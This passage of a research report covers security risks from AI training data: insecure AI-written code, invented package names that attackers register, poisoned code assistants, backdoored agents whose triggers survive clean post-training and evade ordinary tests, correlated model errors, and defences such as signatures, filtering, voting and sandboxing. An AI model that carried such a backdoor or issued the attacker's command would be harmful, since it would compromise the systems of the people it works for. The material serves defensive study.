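Improta and colleagues trained one model on all their data and another on filtered data. To hash the number of a vehicle listing, the first model used MD5 and the second used SHA-256, which the checker recommends. This supports the explanation that models learn insecure code from their training data, although a listing number may not need protection at all. Outdated libraries were rare among the problems the checker found in the training data, where compatibility and performance problems together made up less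 than 2 percent.

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites work by Kharma and colleagues in which models often defaulted to outdated or insecure practices. The extent varied by language and library. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of the examples' age from the effect of their number, because old code is also plentiful.

### Requests that do not mention security

A model may be able to write safe code but not do so because nothing in the request calls for it. Pearce's team showed that the surrounding code strongly affects Copilot's output by requesting a database function and changing one thing in the file at a time.

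| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| A comment asking for "a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| A safe database function already in the file | 0 of 18 |
| An unsafe database function already in the file | 17 of 18 |

Copilot had learned both ways of writing the function and continued with whichever one the existing code used. Asking for secure code did not help, though the difference between six and ten could be due to chance.

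Newer models also follow the code they are given. One Python task supplied an unsafe tool for reading data files, and about four in five of the working programs used it. The JavaScript version supplied a tool that is safe by default, and none of its working programs had the flaw. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two agents to build the same web application without specifying its security. After 33 attacks on the finished code, they attributed the scores mostly to the web framework, the ready-made software on which the application was built.

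More specific security instructions have helped, though only slightly on whole projects. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six models on the same 119 small tasks. On average, the models produced a working and secure solution within ten attempts for fewer than half of the tasks, and guidance about each task's risks raised that share. On whole projects, when Zhao's team told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which weakness to avoid, the share of working and secure solutions rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, or about six more features out of 186. The baseline instructions already included a general reminder about security, so forgetting to ask for secure code explains only part of the problem in large projects.

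### Packages that do not exist

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python. A language model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, because it produces names that resemble those in its training data without looking them up. Trying to install such a package usually fails, but anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker has done so, the same command installs the attacker's software.

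*Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned of it. Without this rule, an attacker who registered an invented name would lower the measured rate of invented packages.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined how often 16 models recommended software packages that did not exist. The models made more than a million recommendations in answer to about 40,000 programming questions, according to a summary in *PackMonitor* (2026). On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages from commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent from open models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that the rate also depended on model size and programming language.

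Attackers can exploit invented package names because models often repeat them. Spracklen's team took the prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times, and 43 percent of the names came back every time. An attacker can ask a popular model common questions and register the names that recur, without touching the training data.

In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported a harmless trial of this method. He registered an empty package under a name that models had invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The trial shows that people or their tools install such packages.

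The problem persists in smaller models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented an average of 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named. Giving the models relevant reference material before they answered lowered this to 11.5 percent. The first figure would have been 32.3 percent if it had counted Python's built-in modules, which are not in the package registry, as invented. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named, so the average is a poor guide to the leading commercial models.

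### Poisoned code assistants

An attacker could also plant insecure examples. Schuster and colleagues showed in 2021 that planted code could make a completion tool suggest an insecure setting of the attacker's choice. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) extended this to longer passages of insecure code. It poisoned 0.2 percent of the fine-tuning data of a 350-million-parameter model and requested ten suggestions per prompt. With openly planted code, about 42 percent of relevant prompts produced at least one insecure suggestion.

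A second version hid the insecure code in comments and documentation, which automatic checkers tend to skip, and also succeeded on 41 percent of prompts. A third never showed the most suspicious part of the code in full and succeeded on 20 percent. If each suggestion had the same chance of being insecure, these results would mean that about 5 percent of individual suggestions were insecure with the first two versions and 2 percent with the third.

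Improta's paper also describes an experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on fewer than 700 functions and varied the share that was vulnerable. The share of vulnerable output rose faster than the share of vulnerable functions in the training data. Both experiments poisoned small fine-tuning sets, where far fewer clean examples dilute the attacker's than in pretraining. The backdoored agents that Hu's team trained are closer to a pretraining attack, but that attack needed far more planted text.

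### More AI-written code and more AI review

Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75 percent of its new code, and Anthropic said AI wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. These self-reported figures do not measure how much of the code was insecure or how carefully people reviewed it. Multiplying them by the failure rates above would not give a valid estimate of the number of flaws, because the tests, unlike most everyday coding, consist entirely of tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make.

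Current models are also good at finding and repairing flaws. Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026) tests both abilities, and its top three models scored between 78 and 80 percent as of 5 November 2026. Schneier (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, which is generally available, comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* cites models that found unknown flaws in software that experts and automatic tools had already searched thoroughly.

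None of these evaluations compares the flaws that AI adds to software with those it removes. For new code, the balance depends on how much of it a company reviews:

flaws left = flaws written × (1 − share reviewed × share repaired)

If AI tools introduced 1,000 flaws and a review repaired 78 percent of those in the code it covered, 220 would remain if it covered all the code and 610 if it covered half. Models may not match their benchmark scores on a company's own software, and attackers can use the same models to search for the remaining flaws.

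The formula also assumes that the reviewer can see what the writer missed. Before Claude 4 Sonnet wrote each feature, Zhao's team asked it to pick the likely weaknesses from a list. It chose about seven per task, but when its code worked but was insecure, those choices included the actual weakness only 56 percent of the time. A separate reviewing model might do better, unless it was trained on the same code.

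## When many AI systems are trained on the same data

Language models from different companies give the same wrong answers more often than they would if they guessed at random. Shared training data is a likely cause, but hard questions and similar training methods may also contribute, and researchers have not yet separated these effects. A shared fault endangers networks on a large scale only if it remains after each developer's post-training, is useful to an attacker and occurs in systems with enough access to do damage.

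### Ten systems with one shared flaw

Separate faults can cause as many failures in total as a shared fault, but on different inputs. A shared fault makes the systems fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose ten companies each use a different program to screen incoming files, and each program wrongly accepts 5 percent of malicious files. If the programs fail independently, the chance that all ten accept the same malicious file is

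0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³, or about one in 10 trillion

Now suppose that 2 percent of malicious files hit a flaw that all ten programs learned from the same data. Each program also has faults of its own, which make it accept a share q of the remaining files. If each program still accepts 5 percent overall, then

0.02 + 0.98q = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.031

and the chance that all ten fail together is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031¹⁰, or almost exactly 2 percent.

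| For one malicious file | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A given program fails | 5% | 5% |
| At least one program fails | 40% | 28% |
| At least six programs fail | 1 in 360,000 | 2% |
| All ten programs fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 2% |

A company that tests only its own program gets the same 5 percent in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the flaw is shared. The shared flaw makes it less likely that at least one program fails on a given file, because the failures fall on the same files. An organisation that used all ten programs at different sites, and would suffer equally from a break-in at any of them, could therefore be slightly better off with the shared flaw. The added danger is that all ten programs fail together, so an attacker who finds one file that exploits the shared flaw can use it against all ten companies. With independent faults, a file gets past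 an average of 0.5 of the ten programs, so the attacker would need several different files to break into every company.

### What AI systems share

Competing developers draw on many of the same sources. Several of the largest developers train on Common Crawl's archive, and their models learn to program largely from the same public code. Many smaller products are fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

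Developers also train models on the output of other models, a method called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of DeepSeek-R1 used its output to train versions of Qwen and Llama, two other families of open models. Other people have trained open models from five developers on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Models with different names and designs may therefore have learned from the same source.

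Researchers find it harder to establish how much the systems' training data overlap, but they can sometimes infer a common source from a distinctive error. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. The term later appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

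Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the original articles to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the false term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers could not inspect the commercial datasets, so they compared what is known about the models' training data and inferred that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

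### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Test collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
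|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined an older group of 37 models. All 37 failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions. If the models had picked wrong answers to these questions at random, an average of about 23 percent would have chosen the most common one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23 and 100 percent. Some of these questions may have a wrong answer key, in which case the models agreed because they were right.

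Shared errors limit the value of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but wrong answers too often won the vote.

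Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models, the judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random.

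The random comparison exaggerates the effect because answers to different requests have different subjects. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the earlier study's threshold for strong similarity. The original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. But neither team collected answers from people, who might also often compare time to a river.

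### Shared data or hard questions

Kim and colleagues looked for features that predict when two models will agree on errors. In the Hugging Face collection, pairs with the same basic design agreed 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 points more often. In HELM, pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. The analysis did not include training data, so it cannot show how much of the agreement comes from shared sources.

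Question difficulty alone can make failures coincide. Suppose 10 percent of questions are hard, and two unrelated models each fail on half of the hard questions and 2 percent of the easy ones. Each fails on 6.8 percent of all questions. If difficulty did not matter, both would fail on 0.068², or 0.46 percent. The actual figure is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percent

The models fail together more than five times as often as expected, without any shared flaw.

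Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this correction to the two collections that Kim's team had used. They estimated the probability that a model is right as

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for it, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also account for wrong options that tempt most models. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

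This result does not show that shared data is harmless, because the formula estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models learned the same false statement, the formula would rate the question about it as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this problem with 57 simple programs that predict a person's income. The 40 programs of one type seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but their similarity became visible when they added other types to the comparison. The researchers could not tell whether the HELM models are independent or so similar that the method cannot detect their similarity.

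A clearer test is to vary what the systems share. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, trained groups of models to make predictions about people and compared how often every model failed on the same person with how often independent models would:

H = (observed rate at which all models fail) / (product of the models' failure rates)

H is the rate at which systems fail together divided by the rate expected if their failures were independent, so independent failures give an H of 1. Any two of the ten file-screening programs with a shared flaw fail together 2.09% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent, which gives an H of about 8.4. On three datasets, sharing training data reliably increased joint failure. This is direct evidence that data matters, although the systems were far simpler than current language models.

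Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Failures coincided more when developers trained only a simple final layer on top of the unchanged base model than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Two products built on the same open-weight model may therefore share many or relatively few of its faults, depending on how their makers adapted it.

Evidence from current commercial models is less direct. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about writing systems from the models of four competing developers. The models departed from the reference data in very similar ways, with pairwise correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The paper attributes this to the text that all such models learn from. The similarity is unlikely to come from a quirk of any one company's training, but similar post-training or difficult questions could also produce it.

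Models can be equally accurate without making the same errors. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but standard training often fails to produce this variety.

### Software monoculture and independent programs

Long before language models, security specialists made a similar argument about monocultures, a term borrowed from farming for populations with very little variety. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, credits the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest with probably the first use of the word in computing, in 1997. *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), made the argument widely known. *Monopolies and security*, a news item on the site LWN, summarises the report's claim that when one system is vulnerable, all are. Ward (2003), in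 *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, quotes the report's aim to "break the monoculture".

In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would add variety within Windows by scrambling parts of its code, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Copies of one product can therefore differ in ways that hinder an attack. This remedy is hard to apply to a language model, because rearranging the code around the model does not change its learned parameters.

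In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, showing how quickly a shared fault can spread. Training data did not cause that outage, and a fault in training data would spread more slowly because developers collect data and release models on their own schedules.

Different products can have the same faults, as an experiment with human programmers found. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 students at two universities who each wrote a program from the same description of a missile-defence task. The students were not allowed to discuss their work. The researchers ran the programs on one million random tests and counted the tests on which at least two failed.

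In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent programs, 23 language models and three programming languages.

| | Students | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | about 126 | about 115 |

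The ratios in the last two rows do not show that the agents were more independent than the students, because a few bad programs strongly affect the expected number. Among the agents' Python programs alone, joint failures were 17 times as common as expected.

Knight and Leveson found that about half of the students' faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student considered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. Many agents also made the same geometric error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Since people who worked separately also made mistakes in common, the agents' joint failures do not prove that their shared training data was at fault.

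For security, however, the cause of a shared failure may not matter much, because an attacker can exploit the failure whatever produced it. The cause does affect which remedy will work. Different training data could remove an error that models learned from a common source, but might not prevent failures that occur because a problem is hard. According to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures.

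Variety can still help when failures are not fully independent. When Ron's team combined programs in groups of three and took the majority result, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct an error that two of the three programs share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar limit in Nogueira and colleagues' study of twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

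### From shared data to large-scale harm

How much damage a shared fault does depends first on whether it enters several models. The microscopy term appeared in models from two companies, and models from seven developers left out the same protection against forged log entries. However, developers filter their data differently, so a page in Common Crawl may reach some models and not others.

Different filters offer limited protection, because an attacker can plant the same message on many pages and does not need the same page to survive in every dataset. Suppose a crawler collects 10,000 planted pages with the same message, and three developers each independently keep 5 percent of them. On average, only about one page ends up in all three datasets, but each dataset still contains about 500 pages with the message.

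A fault must also survive post-training, which differs between companies. The command-line backdoor in Hu's experiment survived, while Graf's larger models lost most of their planted preference. Each experiment used one general approach to post-training, so neither shows whether the same planted text would affect several companies' products. The mixed results on shared base models give sceptics another reason to doubt that it would. But the common mistakes in AI-written code have survived many developers' post-training, perhaps because a program with a security flaw can still do what the user asked. The evidence for large-scale harm is currently stronger for these ordinary mistakes than for planted backdoors.

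The fault must then be one that an attacker can reach and use. Most of the shared errors researchers have measured are wrong answers to exam questions, which would not help anyone break into a network. An attacker also has to find a shared weakness and get the right input to each model through the software around it. However, anyone can study an open-weight model in private and then try the same attack on other models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that after training on output from the same model, groups of language models became easier to compromise with a small number of attacks.

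Finally, the affected systems can do damage only if they have enough access, as agents that run commands or install software may. Companies can restrict that access, and independent safeguards can stop a model's mistake from causing harm.

Those safeguards help much less if they miss the same flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that this can happen when similar models write software, defend it and test it. Suppose a model leaves 1,000 flaws in a company's code, and two other models each miss 20 percent of them. About 40 flaws remain after both checks if the two models miss flaws independently, but 200 remain if they miss the same ones.

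In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a quick comparison with farming does not show that a shared algorithm is harmful, and that common objections to shared algorithms fail or are not decisive. Raghavan had helped develop the theory of algorithmic monoculture in 2021. The paper's argument concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, where applicants are not usually searching for an input that defeats every system at once, but attackers in cybersecurity have a reason to search for one.

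The microscopy error is a documented case of one data fault affecting several models, but it was not a cyber incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists researchers, publishers and readers among those affected. None of the studies cited above traces a large cyber incident to flawed training data. Such a link would be hard to prove because insecure code can look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Even if investigators knew a model wrote the code, they would usually need the developer's private training records to find out where the model learned the flaw.

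## How training data can be protected, and the limits of each method

Developers can check where data came from, filter it, limit the influence of any one example, test the finished model and restrict what it can do. None of these methods reliably finds a few hundred well-disguised documents in a web-scale collection, so the restrictions on the finished system have to limit the harm from faults that get through.

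### Hashes, signatures and source records

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer who knows the correct hash of a dataset can therefore tell whether anyone has altered the copy they received.

A digital signature stops an intruder from replacing both the dataset and its published hash unnoticed. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The intruder can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the secret key.

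The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having everyone who later changes it sign the new version. They also recommend an append-only log, to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove them. One common design includes the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

where H is the hash function and recordₜ describes the change at step t. Altering an old record changes its hash and every later one, so the alteration is easy to detect. The agencies advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database.

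Such records would hinder several of the attacks described earlier. A signed list of image hashes reveals images that changed after someone bought the expired domain hosting them. If Wikipedia signs a snapshot only after editors have had time to review it, a false edit is less likely to remain in it. After an attack, investigators who find one planted file in a malware dataset can use the records to look up who submitted it, remove that person's other files and identify the models trained on them.

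Ordinary web pages are harder to protect. The NSA and its partners point out that a crawled page has no trusted original to compare it with, and that pages change so freely that the size of a change reveals little. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by keeping an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the Pravda network has about 150, so its articles would appear well confirmed under a simple count. The rule would also discard anything that only one site has published. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data not to use it until some trust infrastructure exists.

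Companies that build on another developer's model often cannot check its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that access to a model's parameters does not ensure access to its training data or documentation. The NSA and its partners recommend asking the supplier to certify that the data contained no known compromised material. But a supplier could truthfully certify a dataset with a backdoor that nobody had found.

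### A signed falsehood

A digital signature lets a developer check who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether its contents are correct. If the company that wrote the router guide signs it, the signature will be valid even though the guide tells readers to leave the factory password unchanged.

The signature shows only that someone with the company's key signed this exact text. The advice may still be unsound, and the company may no longer control its key. The identical guide by the writer who wanted to mislead language models could have an equally valid signature.

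Content credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. According to the NSA and its partners, they help people judge whether a file is authentic, but cannot show on their own whether its content is true. A developer still has to decide which signers to trust, and even trustworthy signers make mistakes. The CICIDS2017 dataset, for example, would have contained the same wrong labels if it had been signed.

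### What a filter has to catch

If an attacker plants m documents and a filter catches a share r of them, its recall, the number left is

m × (1 − r)

If an attacker plants 2,500 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 90 percent of them leaves 250, which was enough to give the models in Souly et al. a backdoor that triggers gibberish output. An attacker who knows or guesses the share that the filter catches can also plant more documents to compensate.

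| Documents planted | Recall needed to leave no more than 250 |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90% |
| 25,000 | 99% |
| 250,000 | 99.9% |

Some behaviours need far more than 250 documents, but Hu and colleagues still conclude that filters would have to catch almost every planted document. The planted text is also hard for a filter to recognise. One document looks like a programmer's routine note about a repair. The researchers generated the documents from 10,000 topics and 50 styles, so a search for near-copies would probably catch few of them.

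Filters also remove harmless documents. Olmo 3's web data contained 9.7 billion documents after repeated text was removed. If a filter caught 2,250 of 2,500 planted documents and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would remove about 97 million harmless documents. People could not review that many, so the removal would have to be automatic. Losing a random 1 percent of the data would hardly affect the model, but a filter for suspicious text removes unusual text first, which reduces coverage.

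The NSA and its partners recommend searching for statistical anomalies before training, but they call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical for now to prescribe precise methods. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few planted examples, but Souly's results, published later in 2025, give reason to doubt that this works against backdoors.

Developers may also start filtering less for quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on filtered web text with models trained on the unfiltered pool. As the models grew, the loss curves for the two kinds of data began to cross, and they crossed earlier in larger models. If commercial models behave the same way, their developers will have less reason to discard poor text, and more planted pages could end up in the training data.

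### Filtering out a whole topic

Filters have worked better for keeping a model from learning a whole subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier could then check the rest. This two-stage process used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document with two or more terms, about 8.4 percent of the total.

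The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous subject, and their general abilities showed no decline. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining did.

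But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore look up the information that was removed from its training data.

An imperfect filter can remove most of the knowledge of a subject from training data, because that knowledge is usually spread over many documents, each of which teaches the model a little. But a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents that repeat the same rule, so the ones a filter misses can be enough to create one.

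Mistakes by the filter matter even when the goal is to remove a whole subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, a method that can take a medical sentence out of a page about farming and leave the rest. With document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. With token filtering, it did as poorly as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. But filtering became much less effective when they randomly reversed a small share of the filter's decisions.

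A developer can compensate for errors by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more harmless text. If a filter caught 99 of every 100 medical documents, but only 45 percent of the documents it removed were medical, it would remove 121 harmless documents along with those 99. Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filtering weakened their models on other subjects too.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also trained their models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed. In simplified form, that step is

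θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on those documents, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, η is the usual step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. Their largest model had 1.03 billion parameters. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring its medical loss down to the unfiltered model's level, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General performance suffered only slightly.

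Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens is hard to compare with the 300 million that O'Brien's filtered models resisted, because the two teams used different tests, subjects and model sizes. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien's team asked specialised questions. A model may quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers could reverse filtering with relatively few resources in models trained on protein sequences. How long the protection lasts therefore depends on the subject, the model and the test.

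O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. Insecure coding may fall between the two, since in Improta's experiment, removing flagged functions from the fine-tuning data nearly halved the security flaws in the model's code.

### Voting among separately trained models

In 2021 Levine and Feizi described a defence that does not require finding the planted data. The developer divides the training examples into groups, using a rule that depends only on the example itself, and trains a separate model on each group. The models then vote on every new case. Adding or removing one training example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

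Suppose 1,000 small models vote on a suspicious file. Of these, 621 classify it as ransomware, 300 as harmless and 79 as something else. The attacker does best by turning votes for ransomware into votes for harmless, which narrows the lead by two each time. After 160 changes the vote is 461 to 460, and ransomware still wins. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the next has n₂, the attacker cannot overturn the result with

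(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2

changes or fewer, rounded down. Here that is (621 − 300 − 1)/2 = 160. Rewriting an example can count as two changes, because the new version may fall into another group.

This guarantee holds however well the attacker disguises the planted examples, but it covers only a limited number of them. On average, 250 planted documents would reach about 221 of the 1,000 groups, which is more than 160, so the guarantee would no longer cover this vote. Most of those groups would receive only one planted document, which is probably too few to create a backdoor, but the guarantee assumes that one is enough.

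A company could train 1,000 small malware classifiers, each on a separate part of the data, if each took only minutes to train. Pretraining large language models this way is impractical. The smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, learned from 5.93 trillion tokens. Split among 1,000 models, that would give each one 5.93 billion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with about 300 million parameters, which would be far weaker. The developer would need 1,000 times as much data and computing power to train 1,000 models of the original size, each on the usual amount of separate text. Every answer would also require running all 1,000 models, and they might have to vote on each token because long answers seldom match exactly.

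The NSA and its partners recommend combining several distinct models because planted data may affect only some of them. But models fine-tuned from the same poisoned base model could all share its backdoor.

### Testing for a hidden backdoor

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. When Hu's team gave its poisoned agents command-line tasks without the trigger, the agents issued the malicious command in no more than 0.06 percent of attempts. On a standard set of such tasks, the largest poisoned agents did slightly better than a clean agent, beginning with the right command element 67.2 percent of the time compared with 64.6 percent.

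Testers can search for the trigger itself, but there are too many possible strings to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of strings of five tokens is

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

A program can narrow the search by changing an input step by step to make a suspicious output more likely, but this method works best when the testers know what output to look for.

Even testers who used the right trigger could miss the backdoor. Hu's largest agents issued the command in response to the rare string in only an estimated 0.35 percent or so of attempts, so testers would need about 860 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

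The company whose name appears in the file-path trigger could detect the backdoor more easily. The backdoor worked about as well on paths that were not in the planted documents as on paths that were, so many paths containing the company's name could set it off. The company might therefore expose the backdoor by repeatedly testing the agent on copies of its own files. Other customers' tests would miss it if their file paths did not contain that name.

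Monitoring a model after release can reveal some attacks. The NSA and its partners suggest that a slow decline in accuracy usually comes from gradual changes in the input data, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. This advice suits a malware classifier retrained every week. But a backdoor planted in pretraining is present from the first day, so monitoring may show no change until someone uses the trigger.

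### Removing what a model has learned

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor from Hu's agents. The table shows results for the largest agents with the more effective kind of planted text. As before, each figure is the share of prompts for which the malicious command appeared at least once in 32 attempts.

| Last stage of clean post-training completed | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
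|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference pairs | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor rarely worked before post-training because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It appeared once the first stage of post-training taught them that format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger. In Souly's language-switching experiment, by contrast, further clean training gradually weakened the backdoor. The effect of clean training therefore depends on the planted behaviour and on how the model learned it.

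Developers can also try to make a finished model unlearn a subject. Experiments with dangerous or medical knowledge suggest that this unlearning is often easy to reverse. One method, called RMU, trains a model so that its internal activity on a subject moves towards a random pattern. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to their largest filtered model, but training on 150,000 tokens of medical text then lowered the model's medical loss to that of an unfiltered model. O'Brien's team tested circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal processing of a chosen subject. Its effect soon disappeared when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that uses unlearning on a model and then adapts the model to its own documents could reverse the unlearning by accident.

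These experiments show that a model can pass a test after a repair and still be close to recovering what the repair was meant to remove. They concerned knowledge, so they do not show how often such methods would remove a planted trigger.

A more reliable repair is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the planted data, remove that data and resume training. This requires saved copies and a record of when each piece of data was used. The developer may also have to repeat almost all of the training, because if 250 planted documents are at random positions in the data, the first one appears on average after only 0.4 percent of the run.

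### Limiting what a system can do

Because developers cannot guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's actions. Whatever triggers harmful behavior, the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, and a separate program can check that command before it runs.

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. The network monitor needs to read records of file transfers, but not to delete files or change passwords. Isolation means running an agent in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, without access to other machines. An operator can also restrict the agent to a list of approved internet addresses. Hu's malicious command downloads a script from the attacker's address, so it would fail if that address were not on the list.

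The operator can require a person's approval for risky actions, such as installing software or sending files outside the company. This safeguard works whether a dangerous command comes from a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake.

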